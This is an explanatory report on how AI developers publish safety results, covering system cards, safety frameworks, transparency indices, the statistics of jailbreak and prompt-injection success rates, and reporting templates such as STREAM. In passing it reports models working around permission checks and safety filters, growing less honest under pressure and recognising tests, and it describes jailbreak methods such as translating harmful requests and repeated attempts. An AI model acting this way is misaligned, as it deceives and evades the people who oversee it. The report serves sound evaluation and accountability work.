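# Standardized and verifiable safety reporting by AI developers: the proposals and what each would achieve

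## What AI developers report about safety today

Companies that build advanced AI models publish safety documents, which for a new model usually cover the dangers the company looked for, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. The practice began with voluntary promises, but the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 have since tied parts of it to legal duties. Each company still chooses most of its own tests and usually runs them itself, so an outsider comparing two of these documents can seldom tell which model is safer or confirm that a reported figure is right.

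### System cards and safety frameworks

A system card, which some companies call a model card or model report, is the document a developer publishes with a new model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company usually publishes a card with each release and, on a separate schedule, a "Risk Report" that covers all its models at once.

A safety framework is a policy, not a report on one model. It describes how a developer will identify severe risks, what level of ability in a model would trigger extra precautions, and what those precautions are. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. Twelve companies have published frameworks in line with commitments they made at the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray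 and colleagues, 2025) counted six others, including the French company Mistral, that had made the same commitments but had not published a framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers, had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

The framework sets the threshold, and the card reports where the model stands against it. Anthropic's policy, for example, sets a threshold, CB-1, for models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training produce a known chemical or biological weapon. A higher threshold, CB-2, is for models that could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model, released with stricter and looser safeguards) placed the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, though Anthropic said it was somewhat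 uncertain of this judgment.

### How developers test a model

An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, most often in biology, chemistry or hacking. Many are automated, with a program grading the model's answers to a set of questions or tasks. Uplift studies are a more expensive form. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes an uplift study as a controlled trial. One group works through steps of a risky laboratory protocol with an AI model, another group has only web search, and the difference between their results estimates the risk that the model adds.

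Refusal tests are simpler. Testers send harmful requests and count how often the model declines. They usually also send harmless requests on sensitive subjects to check whether the model refuses too much. In a jailbreak test, they disguise the harmful request or surround it with tricks meant to get past the safeguards, and the results depend heavily on which tricks they use. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak benchmark, and 0.96 on a set of jailbreak prompts collected from people. A higher score means a safer model on both tests, so either score alone would give readers the wrong impression.

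Tests of honesty and autonomous behaviour examine what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. Testers may give it a long task in a simulated workplace and check whether it lies about having finished, exceeds its permissions or hides what it is doing. They may also pressure it to assert something false. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under such pressure than its other recent models. The company also monitors its own staff's use of its models, and found Mythos 5.1 working around permission checks and safety filters in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

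Red-teaming is the least scripted method. People, sometimes aided by software, act as attackers and search for weaknesses that no fixed test covers. The Frontier Model Forum recommends it for discovering risks that developers can then measure more systematically. Red-teaming is a poor measure by itself because teams with different skills and amounts of time will find different things.

The results of all these methods depend on which version of the model the testers used and how hard they tried. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could run a political influence campaign with fake accounts. During training, the developer saves copies of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint. The final checkpoint will probably refuse the task, and testers can't judge its ability from a score near zero that reflects the refusal.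 They therefore use a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Even that version may fail if they ask once in plain words, but succeed once they give it software tools, better prompts, more computing time or some extra training. This effort to draw out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and testers who do little of it get a low, reassuring score.

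In a test of this kind by Anthropic, the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 fell well short of the ability needed to run a campaign alone, and the finished model refused the tasks. Five weeks later, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic links to one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and appeared too easy to tell strong models apart.

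### From two pages to three hundred

The documents developed from a much more modest proposal. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at Google, suggested that every released machine-learning model come with a record of one to two pages. They had narrow models in mind, and their two worked examples are a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. Commercial face-recognition systems had failed far more often on darker-skinned women, and the errors had come to light only after the systems were in use, so they wanted model cards to break down results by group. The template has nine headings, from "Model Details" and "Intended Use" to "Caveats and Recommendations".

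When Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, one stated aim was to let buyers and policymakers compare the cards of different models. They pointed to the electronics industry, where a component comes with a datasheet of its performance under different test conditions. They observed that machine learning had no standard stress tests and no standard format for reporting them. Their template did not supply the tests, and it let developers adapt the headings and withhold proprietary training methods.

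Cards for the most capable models now run to hundreds of pages. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each card, put the June 2026 card for those two models at 319 pages. The September card is more than 200 pages long and covers subjects that the 2018 template did not, such as the model's ability to evade monitoring and its possible welfare. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, but it generally took figures for rival models from the rivals' own publications or from public leaderboards.

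The cards are long but hard to compare, even for one company over one summer. Anthropic's July and September cards have the same main chapters in the same order, but the July card introduced a hacking benchmark named CyScenarioBench, and the September card has no section for it. Cards from different companies are even harder to compare. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) tried to compare the published evidence after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all released models in a single week. They found that the companies often test different things, and that companies reporting the same benchmark may have used different versions, tools or settings.

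### Late and missing cards in 2025

Developers can postpone or skip publishing a model card. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one, though it presented the model as its most capable yet. According to Fortune (2025), critics said this broke public commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google told Fortune that any suggestion of broken commitments was "inaccurate". In mid-April, Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which it promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager".

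A longer report appeared in late June, three months after the launch. British lawmakers later accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. Google replied that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked the model (Fortune, 2025). That may well be true, but it does not address the complaint, which was about what the public could read and when.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch, whose report AllSides (2025) reproduced, that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", meaning that it was not among the most capable. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a card, although its own framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues describe a change to xAI's framework that seems more troubling than the missing card. An earlier draft had specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4's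 results on hacking tests exceeded, but the final version, published in August, no longer had them.

Google and OpenAI each relied on its own definition of when a model needed documentation. Google treated the March launch as a preview whose full documentation could wait, and OpenAI decided that its model was not the kind that needed a card.

### How much developers disclose

The broadest measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have compiled since 2023. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products build on.) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks; and 36 cover its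 use after release. Companies earn points for disclosing information, regardless of what it shows.

The researchers approached 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports. For six more, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered public information with some help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored every indicator for every company and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it put into dealing with the Index.

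The Index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the first edition's 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney, a maker of image models, scored 14 each. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36.

That 18-point fall is not a like-for-like comparison. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were reworked and only nine were unchanged. Several indicators became stricter. A company could once earn a point for any clear description of what its model can do, but now it must list the capabilities it specifically optimized for in the later stages of training. To get credit for a reproducible evaluation, it must now publish the code and prompts. The companies also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's page, lists xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba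 and DeepSeek as newcomers. Half as many companies wrote their own reports as in 2024.

There is some evidence that disclosure really did decline. All six of the following companies faced the same new indicators, but Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost two to six. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Disclosure seems to be poor, and a few companies seem to have become more secretive, but the size of the average drop should carry little weight. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026; Wan and colleagues published the journal version of the 2025 paper that year.

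The indicators on safety testing are more informative than the total. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards work. Only IBM released enough for an outsider to repeat its risk evaluations, and no company did so for its safeguard evaluations. Wan and colleagues explain the imbalance by incentives, since good capability results help sell a product, while published risks could expose a company to lawsuits. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, also earned no points for describing the model itself, such as its size and architecture, even though the 2018 template included basic architecture under its first heading.

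### How much the frameworks commit developers to

Stelling and colleagues at the research organization SaferAI rated the twelve published safety frameworks, much as the Index rates disclosure. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%.

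Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, G42 of Abu Dhabi 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would reach 54%, so much of the shortfall is not due to unsolved science. The raters acknowledge that their standard is demanding, because the comparison industries had decades to develop their methods. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is for a May 2025 version of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

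Every company scored below 25% on the criterion for stating how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often rest on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. Companies frequently write that they "may consider" a step as significant as pausing development, so an outsider cannot later show that they broke a promise. Seven of the twelve frameworks have no role for internal audit.

The raters took each framework at face value and scored whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good. A company that ignores its detailed framework would therefore score higher than one with careful internal practice but a thin framework. Stelling and colleagues write that outsiders cannot tell the two apart without independent auditing.

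## What makes safety results comparable, and what makes them checkable

Two safety results are comparable if a difference between them comes from the models and not from how the developers tested them. A result is verifiable to the degree that someone other than the developer can confirm it. Proposals for better safety reporting are often presented as achieving both, but a report can have one property without the other.

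### The conditions for a fair comparison

Suppose two developers each publish a percentage for how often their model helps with harmful requests. To compare the percentages, a reader needs to know that both developers measured the same behaviour and used the same test items, or different items of known relative difficulty. Both developers must also have put the same effort into elicitation, allowed the same number of attempts and scored the answers in the same way. The reader also needs to know which version of each model the developer tested, and how much each percentage would change if the developer reran the test.

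Elicitation alone can change a safety result from reassuring to alarming. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), an automated attack on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded for 2% of harmful requests when the model worked alone. The rate rose to between 38% and 60% when the model ran inside five harnesses, the software that gives a model tools and instructions so it can work as an agent.

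Scoring can matter even more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open models and scored the answers in three ways. One attack translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when a program checked only for stock refusal phrases, and 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. This change in scoring method moved it from first to last among the eight attacks. Many of its apparent successes were useless to an attacker. Of 50 answers that the researchers reviewed from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

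Outside testers can't always tell which model they have reached. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, several independent organizations reported that they could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5. The model refused some test prompts, or the system passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so a score could reflect both models. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) notes that many tests reach a model through a programming interface, and that the product people use may behave differently.

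Reporting the uncertainty in results keeps readers from ranking models on noise. On a new election-integrity test, Anthropic found that Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91% of conversations and Opus 4.8 in 90%, with a margin of error of plus or minus four points, so the test does not show which model is better. In many other tables, Anthropic bolds the best score and warns that the bolding ignores the margin of error.

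### How the number of attempts can reverse a ranking

An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which an attacker gets a model to do what it should refuse. Suppose Developer A makes one attempt at each request and reports a rate of 2%. Developer B makes 100 attempts at each request, counts the request as a success if any of them works, and reports 40%. B's rate is twenty times A's, but this doesn't show that A's model is safer, because B made more attempts at each request.

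If attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, p, the chance that at least one of K attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For A's model, 100 attempts would give 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. For B's model, solving 1 − (1 − p)^100 = 0.40 would give a p of about 0.5%.

| | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 2% (reported) | about 87% |
| Developer B | about 0.5% | 40% (reported) |

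B's model is safer in both columns, so the published figures put the two models in the wrong order.

The reversal depends on the assumption, and real attacks often violate it. Some requests are much easier to get past a model than others, so a request that has failed once is more likely to fail again. In the extreme case, 2% of requests would always work on A's model and the rest never would. A's rate would then stay at 2% however many attempts the attacker made, and A's model would be the safer one after 100 attempts. Simply repeating each request 100 times could therefore give A a rate anywhere between 2% and 87%, and an attacker who learns from each refusal might do better still. The two published figures aren't enough to determine which model is safer.

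Measured rates over repeated attempts tend to be well below what independent attempts would produce. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's results for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts would have produced about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, the rate rose from 46.0% for one run to only 55.0% for four, compared with about 91% if the runs were independent.

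Anthropic reports a similar pattern for Opus 4.8, tested with reasoning turned on and without extra safeguards. An attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. About 7% of the attempts succeeded, all of them in 23 scenarios (58%). If each attempt had independently had a 7% chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in all 40. Anthropic published both figures, but a developer that published only one could truthfully report an attack success rate of either 7% or 58%.

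Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate the success rate for many attempts from a smaller sample. They assume that each request has its own chance of success and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have not succeeded after N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is small when many requests have almost no chance of success. If all requests had the same chance of success, the share would shrink exponentially, which is much faster. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method.

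Their estimate holds only for the attacker, model, scoring method and set of requests tested. They also found that attacks can change rank as the number of attempts grows. Of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the one that was weaker with a single attempt was ahead by the fifteenth. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, accordingly advises against extrapolating from single-attempt results unless the tester states how attempts depend on each other, how many there were and when the attacker stopped.

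Developers could more simply publish the success rate at several numbers of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this, and one of their experiments shows why. They put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, without a jailbreak. Their stricter grader counted no successes with one answer per request, but with 100 answers per request it counted successes for half of the requests. An informal check by hand put that second figure at about 42%. The models were small and the researchers did not repeat the full experiment, so we can infer little about today's leading systems from the exact figures.

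### When two rates measure the same thing

In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, explain more generally why comparisons of attack success rates fail. They compare the rate to a survival rate in a drug trial, which doctors use to estimate how patients in general would fare. Doctors would not compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The researchers argue that two attack success rates support a conclusion about safety if the underlying quantities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each published rate measures its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

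Their main example of incoherence comes from a study by Huang and colleagues, which reported an 89% success rate for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The study's own attack sampled many answers under different settings, while the rival added a computed string of characters to the request. The study drew 392 answers to each request for its own attack but only one for the rival. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

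Chouldechova and colleagues ran a similar experiment on two Llama 2 models. With one answer per request, the success rate stayed near 20% under nearly all settings. With 49 answers, it climbed as they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random. Higher temperatures hardly changed the average chance of success, but they raised the chance for many requests from almost zero to a small one, and small chances add up over 49 tries. The researchers also sent unmodified harmful requests 50 times each at a high temperature and succeeded on 83% of them. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model, under a somewhat different scoring system. Much of that jailbreak's apparent power may therefore have come from repetition.

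Measurement validity can fail even when both testers allow the same number of attempts, because some test requests labeled "harmful" aren't harmful. One published set includes a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. The set also has ten requests that are supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one of them would clearly do so.

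Grading errors are harder to notice. Let α now stand for the true success rate. If the grader correctly flags a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures, the expected published rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Suppose two models both have a true rate of 50% and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. The published rates could still be 46% and 60%, because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each model's answers. In a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, a rule-based grader put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT grader reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

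A standard test may not be enough, because two developers could use identical requests, attempts and grading software and still publish misleading figures. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask testers to measure the grader's accuracy separately for each model and each kind of attack. They exempt red-teaming that only looks for examples of failure, since one working jailbreak proves a weakness exists, however long it took to find.

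### Comparing one developer's models over time

Comparing two developers is difficult mainly because different people chose the tests. Comparing successive models from one developer avoids that problem but has others. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a company that runs the same benchmark on two versions of its system, after the benchmark's questions have ended up in the newer version's training data. The comparison is invalid even though the procedure is identical. They also argue that an identical procedure isn't always necessary. For example, a test for toxic speech in Canada needs different items in English and French, although both versions should use the same definition of toxic speech.

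Developers also have good reasons to replace old tests. Anthropic stopped reporting a prompt-injection benchmark called ART because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. Readers can't compare scores on ART with scores on its replacement, but Anthropic preserved some continuity by running older models on the new test. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5.

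The same results include rival companies' models, but those comparisons are weaker. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and tested the rivals through their public services, which may have had them. Any such safeguards would probably have made the rivals look safer, so they do not explain why Claude did better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was also at a disadvantage because it had been a target in the competition that produced the attacks, and Anthropic warned that Gemini's result was not directly comparable.

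Such a direct comparison is still unusual. In early 2026, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic published prompt-injection results for up to 200 attempts, while OpenAI and Google published nothing on how the attack success rate rose with repeated attempts.

### Steps of verifiability

A reader's grounds for believing a safety result can be weaker or stronger. There are roughly five steps:

1. The developer asserts the result, and readers have only its word.
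2. The developer describes the test in detail, including the items, settings and scoring. Readers can now criticize the method, but they still take the figure on trust.
3. Outsiders can rerun the test because they have the items, the scoring code and access to the same version of the model.
4. An outsider runs the test or watches the developer run it, with access to material that the public can't see. Readers then rely on the outsider's competence and independence.
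5. Cryptography or secure hardware proves that a particular model produced a particular score on a particular test.

The order is only approximate. A public test that anyone can rerun may deserve more confidence than a private one that a single friendly observer attended. But outsiders usually can't get the helpful-only models that developers use for dangerous-capability tests, which limits what they can rerun. Even technical proof can verify only the score, not that the test measured anything important or that the model would behave the same way when it was not being tested.

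Most published results are on the lower steps. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models from developers, leaderboards and independent testers. They sorted these into roughly 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% of which lacked at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to rerun the test. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside party had reported results; the outside parties gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers gave none.

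For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases. Reuel and colleagues do not conclude that anyone misreported. Different settings could account for many of the gaps, but the missing documentation makes that hard to check, which makes it harder to tell whether the results are comparable.

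Comparability and checkability are separate properties. If every developer used the same tests, number of attempts and scoring rules, the results would fit into one table. But if one company invented its figures, readers couldn't tell from the table, and the comparison would be worthless.

If a developer publishes its test items, code and model, anyone can rerun its safety test and confirm the score. If no other developer uses that test, though, readers still can't tell how the score compares with a rival's. Outsiders could run the test on the rival's model, but they would need funding and suitable access.

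The benchmark developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) hoped that safety benchmarks would allow comparison across the industry, and one wanted them to hold companies accountable. However, one participant's team did not know whether any model developer used its benchmark, even though the team had put it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) argues that a comparative test is more credible when it comes from a source independent of every company whose model it scores.

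### True figures and a false picture

Developers can mislead readers with accurate numbers by leaving out unfavorable ones. Suppose a company tests its model for ten kinds of harm, gets worrying results on three and publishes only the other seven. Outsiders could rerun those seven tests and confirm every figure, and if other companies had used the same tests, the figures would be comparable too. Readers would still think the model was safer than the full results showed.

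Choosing which version of a result to publish creates the same opportunity. Developer B in the earlier example could have reported 0.5% for one attempt and left out the 40% for 100 attempts. A company could also run a test five times and publish the best run, or keep adjusting the scoring until the result looks good. *EvalSafetyGap* warns that relying on developers' own reports exposes the field to selection bias, which would occur even if every developer reported its chosen results honestly.

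To detect selective reporting, an outsider needs to know which tests the developer planned or ran, as well as which it published. Medical researchers register a trial before it starts, so that others can notice if the results never appear. AI testers have barely begun to do this. Reuel and colleagues checked 635 benchmarks for a link to a plan registered in advance and found none. An auditor could also discover omissions, but only by seeing the company's full testing records rather than just confirming the published figures.

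### Limiting a claim to its evidence

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require researchers who withhold evidence to make weaker claims. The paper uses "frontier safety claim" to mean a conclusion drawn from tests, for example that a highly capable model is below a danger threshold or that its safeguards are adequate.

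They argue that these claims affect decisions about releasing and regulating AI, and that researchers in most of machine learning expect fuller disclosure when a claim matters more. In their view, frontier safety reverses this pattern, and they call the reversal an "evidential inversion". Results on ordinary image-recognition benchmarks often come with code, model weights and a fixed test set. Safety reports often give a summary statistic for an evaluation, a few paragraphs on expert red-teaming, and conclusions about society-wide risk with almost no method that an outsider can trace.

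Vishwarupe and colleagues also argue that scientists find measurement errors by reproducing one another's work, and that safety testing is especially prone to such errors. They cite the problems with attack success rates, and evidence that models can recognize tests and behave differently in them. They accept that some secrecy is justified, because a full set of tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons could itself be dangerous. But having a good reason to withhold evidence does not make it stronger, so they conclude that authors should either let qualified outsiders examine the evidence or claim less.

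The third premise is the least secure. The ranking of claims reflects the researchers' own judgment and has only five rows. None of them shows a highly consequential claim from elsewhere in machine learning that met a high standard of disclosure, so the ranking can't establish that safety is an exception. Reuel and colleagues' data also suggest that ordinary benchmark results are much less reproducible than the ranking implies. In their collection, developer-only results were rarer for safety benchmarks (0.8%) than for agent benchmarks (15.1%). But those benchmarks were mostly public, and the worst cases in the argument are private tests for catastrophic risks. The conclusion depends only on the weaker point that important safety claims often lack evidence outsiders can examine, which is well supported.

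Under the proposal, authors would attach a claim inventory to their paper. For each safety claim, they would list the evidence a reader needs, how much of it they will disclose and what remains uncertain. They would also state which checkpoint they tested, in what environment and with which tools and safeguards. The inventory covers several of the conditions for comparability, and Vishwarupe and colleagues align it with STREAM, a reporting standard for dangerous-capability tests. Each claim would fall into one of three tiers.

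| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no material risk | Test items, code, scoring rules, model version and instructions for a rerun | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | Publication is risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for reviewers, and a public summary with reasons for the secrecy | Strong conclusions with stated qualifications |
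| Restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | The claim and the reasons for withholding the evidence | Background only, not a conclusion that a model is safe to release |

For controlled claims, a panel of five to seven people would examine the secret material and publish a short statement on whether it supports the claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with an invented paper about a small model and a private set of 2,400 prompts on weapons of mass destruction. The invented paper claims that the model stays below a danger threshold. The panel agrees but attaches three caveats: the automated grader disagreed with human graders on about 8% of a sample, nobody gave the model agent tools, and nobody checked whether it recognized the test. Anyone can rerun the test behind a second claim, about refusals on a public benchmark. The paper also mentions 90 days of use without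 an escalating incident, which readers may treat as context but not as grounds for release.

The example shows how the panel could be useful without making a secret result public. However, a trial of only five papers would take the panel an estimated 200 to 300 hours. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest starting with the inventory alone, which needs no secure facilities.

They respond to the worry that dangerous material can't be released by pointing out that medical ethics boards and security researchers already examine sensitive material in confidence. Others may object that laboratory tests are weak evidence about real use. They accept that this uncertainty would remain, but the statement of what the authors tested would at least make it visible. They also concede that companies could gain influence over a confidential panel, or that secrets could leak from it. Their remedies are fixed terms,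 logs of who opened which files, and a rule that panel members step aside if they have co-written a paper in the past five years with the authors they are reviewing. That rule seems sensible, but few people are qualified to review, and many of them have worked with the leading companies.

The other two objections are that strict rules might drive AI developers away from the conference, and that developers may not need its approval. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit papers because peer review gives them a legitimacy that a corporate report lacks. They add that if a company can't show its evidence even to a confidential panel, readers learn something about the claim. The reply works for conference papers, but developers make most of their claims about new models in system cards, which they can publish without anyone's approval. A NeurIPS rule wouldn't affect those claims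 unless regulators, customers or the developers themselves adopted the same principle for system cards.

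## Templates for reporting evaluation results

A reporting template is a list of the details a developer should publish with each test result. A well-known example from medicine is the CONSORT guidelines, which list what researchers should report about a clinical trial. A developer can use a template in its system cards without changing its tests or giving outsiders access to its models, so this is probably the easiest safety reporting proposal to adopt.

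### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a template for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its eight creators include staff of the think tank GovAI and of METR and SecureBio, which test AI models for dangerous abilities. They started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had written to analyse earlier test reports, and revised their drafts after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

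They began with chemical and biological tests because security researchers have studied this kind of misuse thoroughly, and because there seems to be more agreement about which abilities would be dangerous than in many other areas. They limited the first version to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, because system cards contain many of them and because uplift studies and red-teaming would need extra criteria. They think much of the standard would also suit tests of hacking.

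STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test should detect, the scores that would suggest it or rule it out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
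| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Performance | 3 | The average or best score, its uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did on the test, or why there is no human comparison and what readers can use instead |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what would have changed it, and how staff reached it |

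Some criteria are alternatives. For example, a developer describes either its human graders or its automated grader. As a result, no more than 23 criteria normally apply to one test.

Each criterion has a minimum and a higher standard for full credit. For elicitation methods, the minimum is to state how testers prompted the model, how they sampled its answers and which tools they gave it. Full credit also requires details such as the limits on computing time, the temperature setting and, if possible, example prompts. A system card gets one point for a criterion if it has the minimum and all or most of the rest, half a point if it has only the minimum, and otherwise nothing. McCaslin and colleagues consider a card detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it gets full credit on every criterion.

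A developer gets credit only for details in the card itself, so expert scores that a benchmark's creators published in their own paper don't count if the developer leaves them out of the card. Because STREAM measures only disclosure, a developer can get full marks for a badly designed test as long as readers can tell from the card that the design was bad.

The interpretation group goes beyond what scientists normally put in a methods section. Developers should state which results would have led them to a different conclusion, and whether they registered this in advance. They should predict how much the model might improve with better prompting and tools over the next three to six months. They should also disclose any serious disagreement among staff and how much time the safety team had to consider the results before release, since some companies have allowed only hours or days.

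The template is three pages of sentences with blanks to fill in. Developers complete the first part once for each model, giving the threats they considered, the versions they tested, their usual elicitation methods and their conclusions. They complete the second part for every test.

### One result before and after

Suppose a developer writes in its system card that its new model scored 41% on a test of virology troubleshooting. Human experts averaged 48%, so the developer concludes that the model lacks dangerous expertise. Most readers would find this reassuring. With the template, the same result might look like this:

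| Part of the template | The developer's entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | A novice trying to grow a dangerous virus, who needs help when laboratory steps fail |
| Threshold | A score below the expert average is evidence against the ability; the developer chose this threshold after seeing the score |
| Test | 100 multiple-choice questions by two virologists, checked by a third, with one sample question that leaves out the name of the virus |
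| Version and safeguards | The released model with all safeguards on; it refused 30 questions, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer |
| Elicitation | One attempt per question, no tools, and no effort to get around refusals |
| Score | 41 correct answers in a single run, with a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 51% |
| Human baseline | Six virologists with internet access and 15 minutes per question |

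The model answered only 70 questions and got 41 right, or about 59%. Someone who got past the safeguards might therefore have an assistant that does better than the experts, though the 30 refused questions may have been harder than the rest. The developer can't conclude from this test that the model lacks the expertise. A careful developer would rerun the test with a helpful-only model, give it tools and allow more attempts.

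The 41% figure is the same in both versions, but the entries about refusals and elicitation undermine the conclusion. Developers tend to omit this kind of detail.

### Three system cards from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, three of STREAM's creators, scored the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards because they were among the most detailed available. All three came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the companies could not have written them to fit it.

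For most tests, two of the three researchers independently scored every criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. Only one researcher made the first assessment of the Gemini card. Each company's safety team could object before the scores became final.

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one card met the minimum on at least one test, and for eight of those, at least one card earned full credit. No card met the minimum for the other seven. The results for individual tests were worse than these totals suggest, because each company disclosed different things.

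| | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria at least partly met | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | At most 11 of 23 on any test | At most 5 of 19 on any test |
| Confidence interval for the virology test | No | No | Yes |
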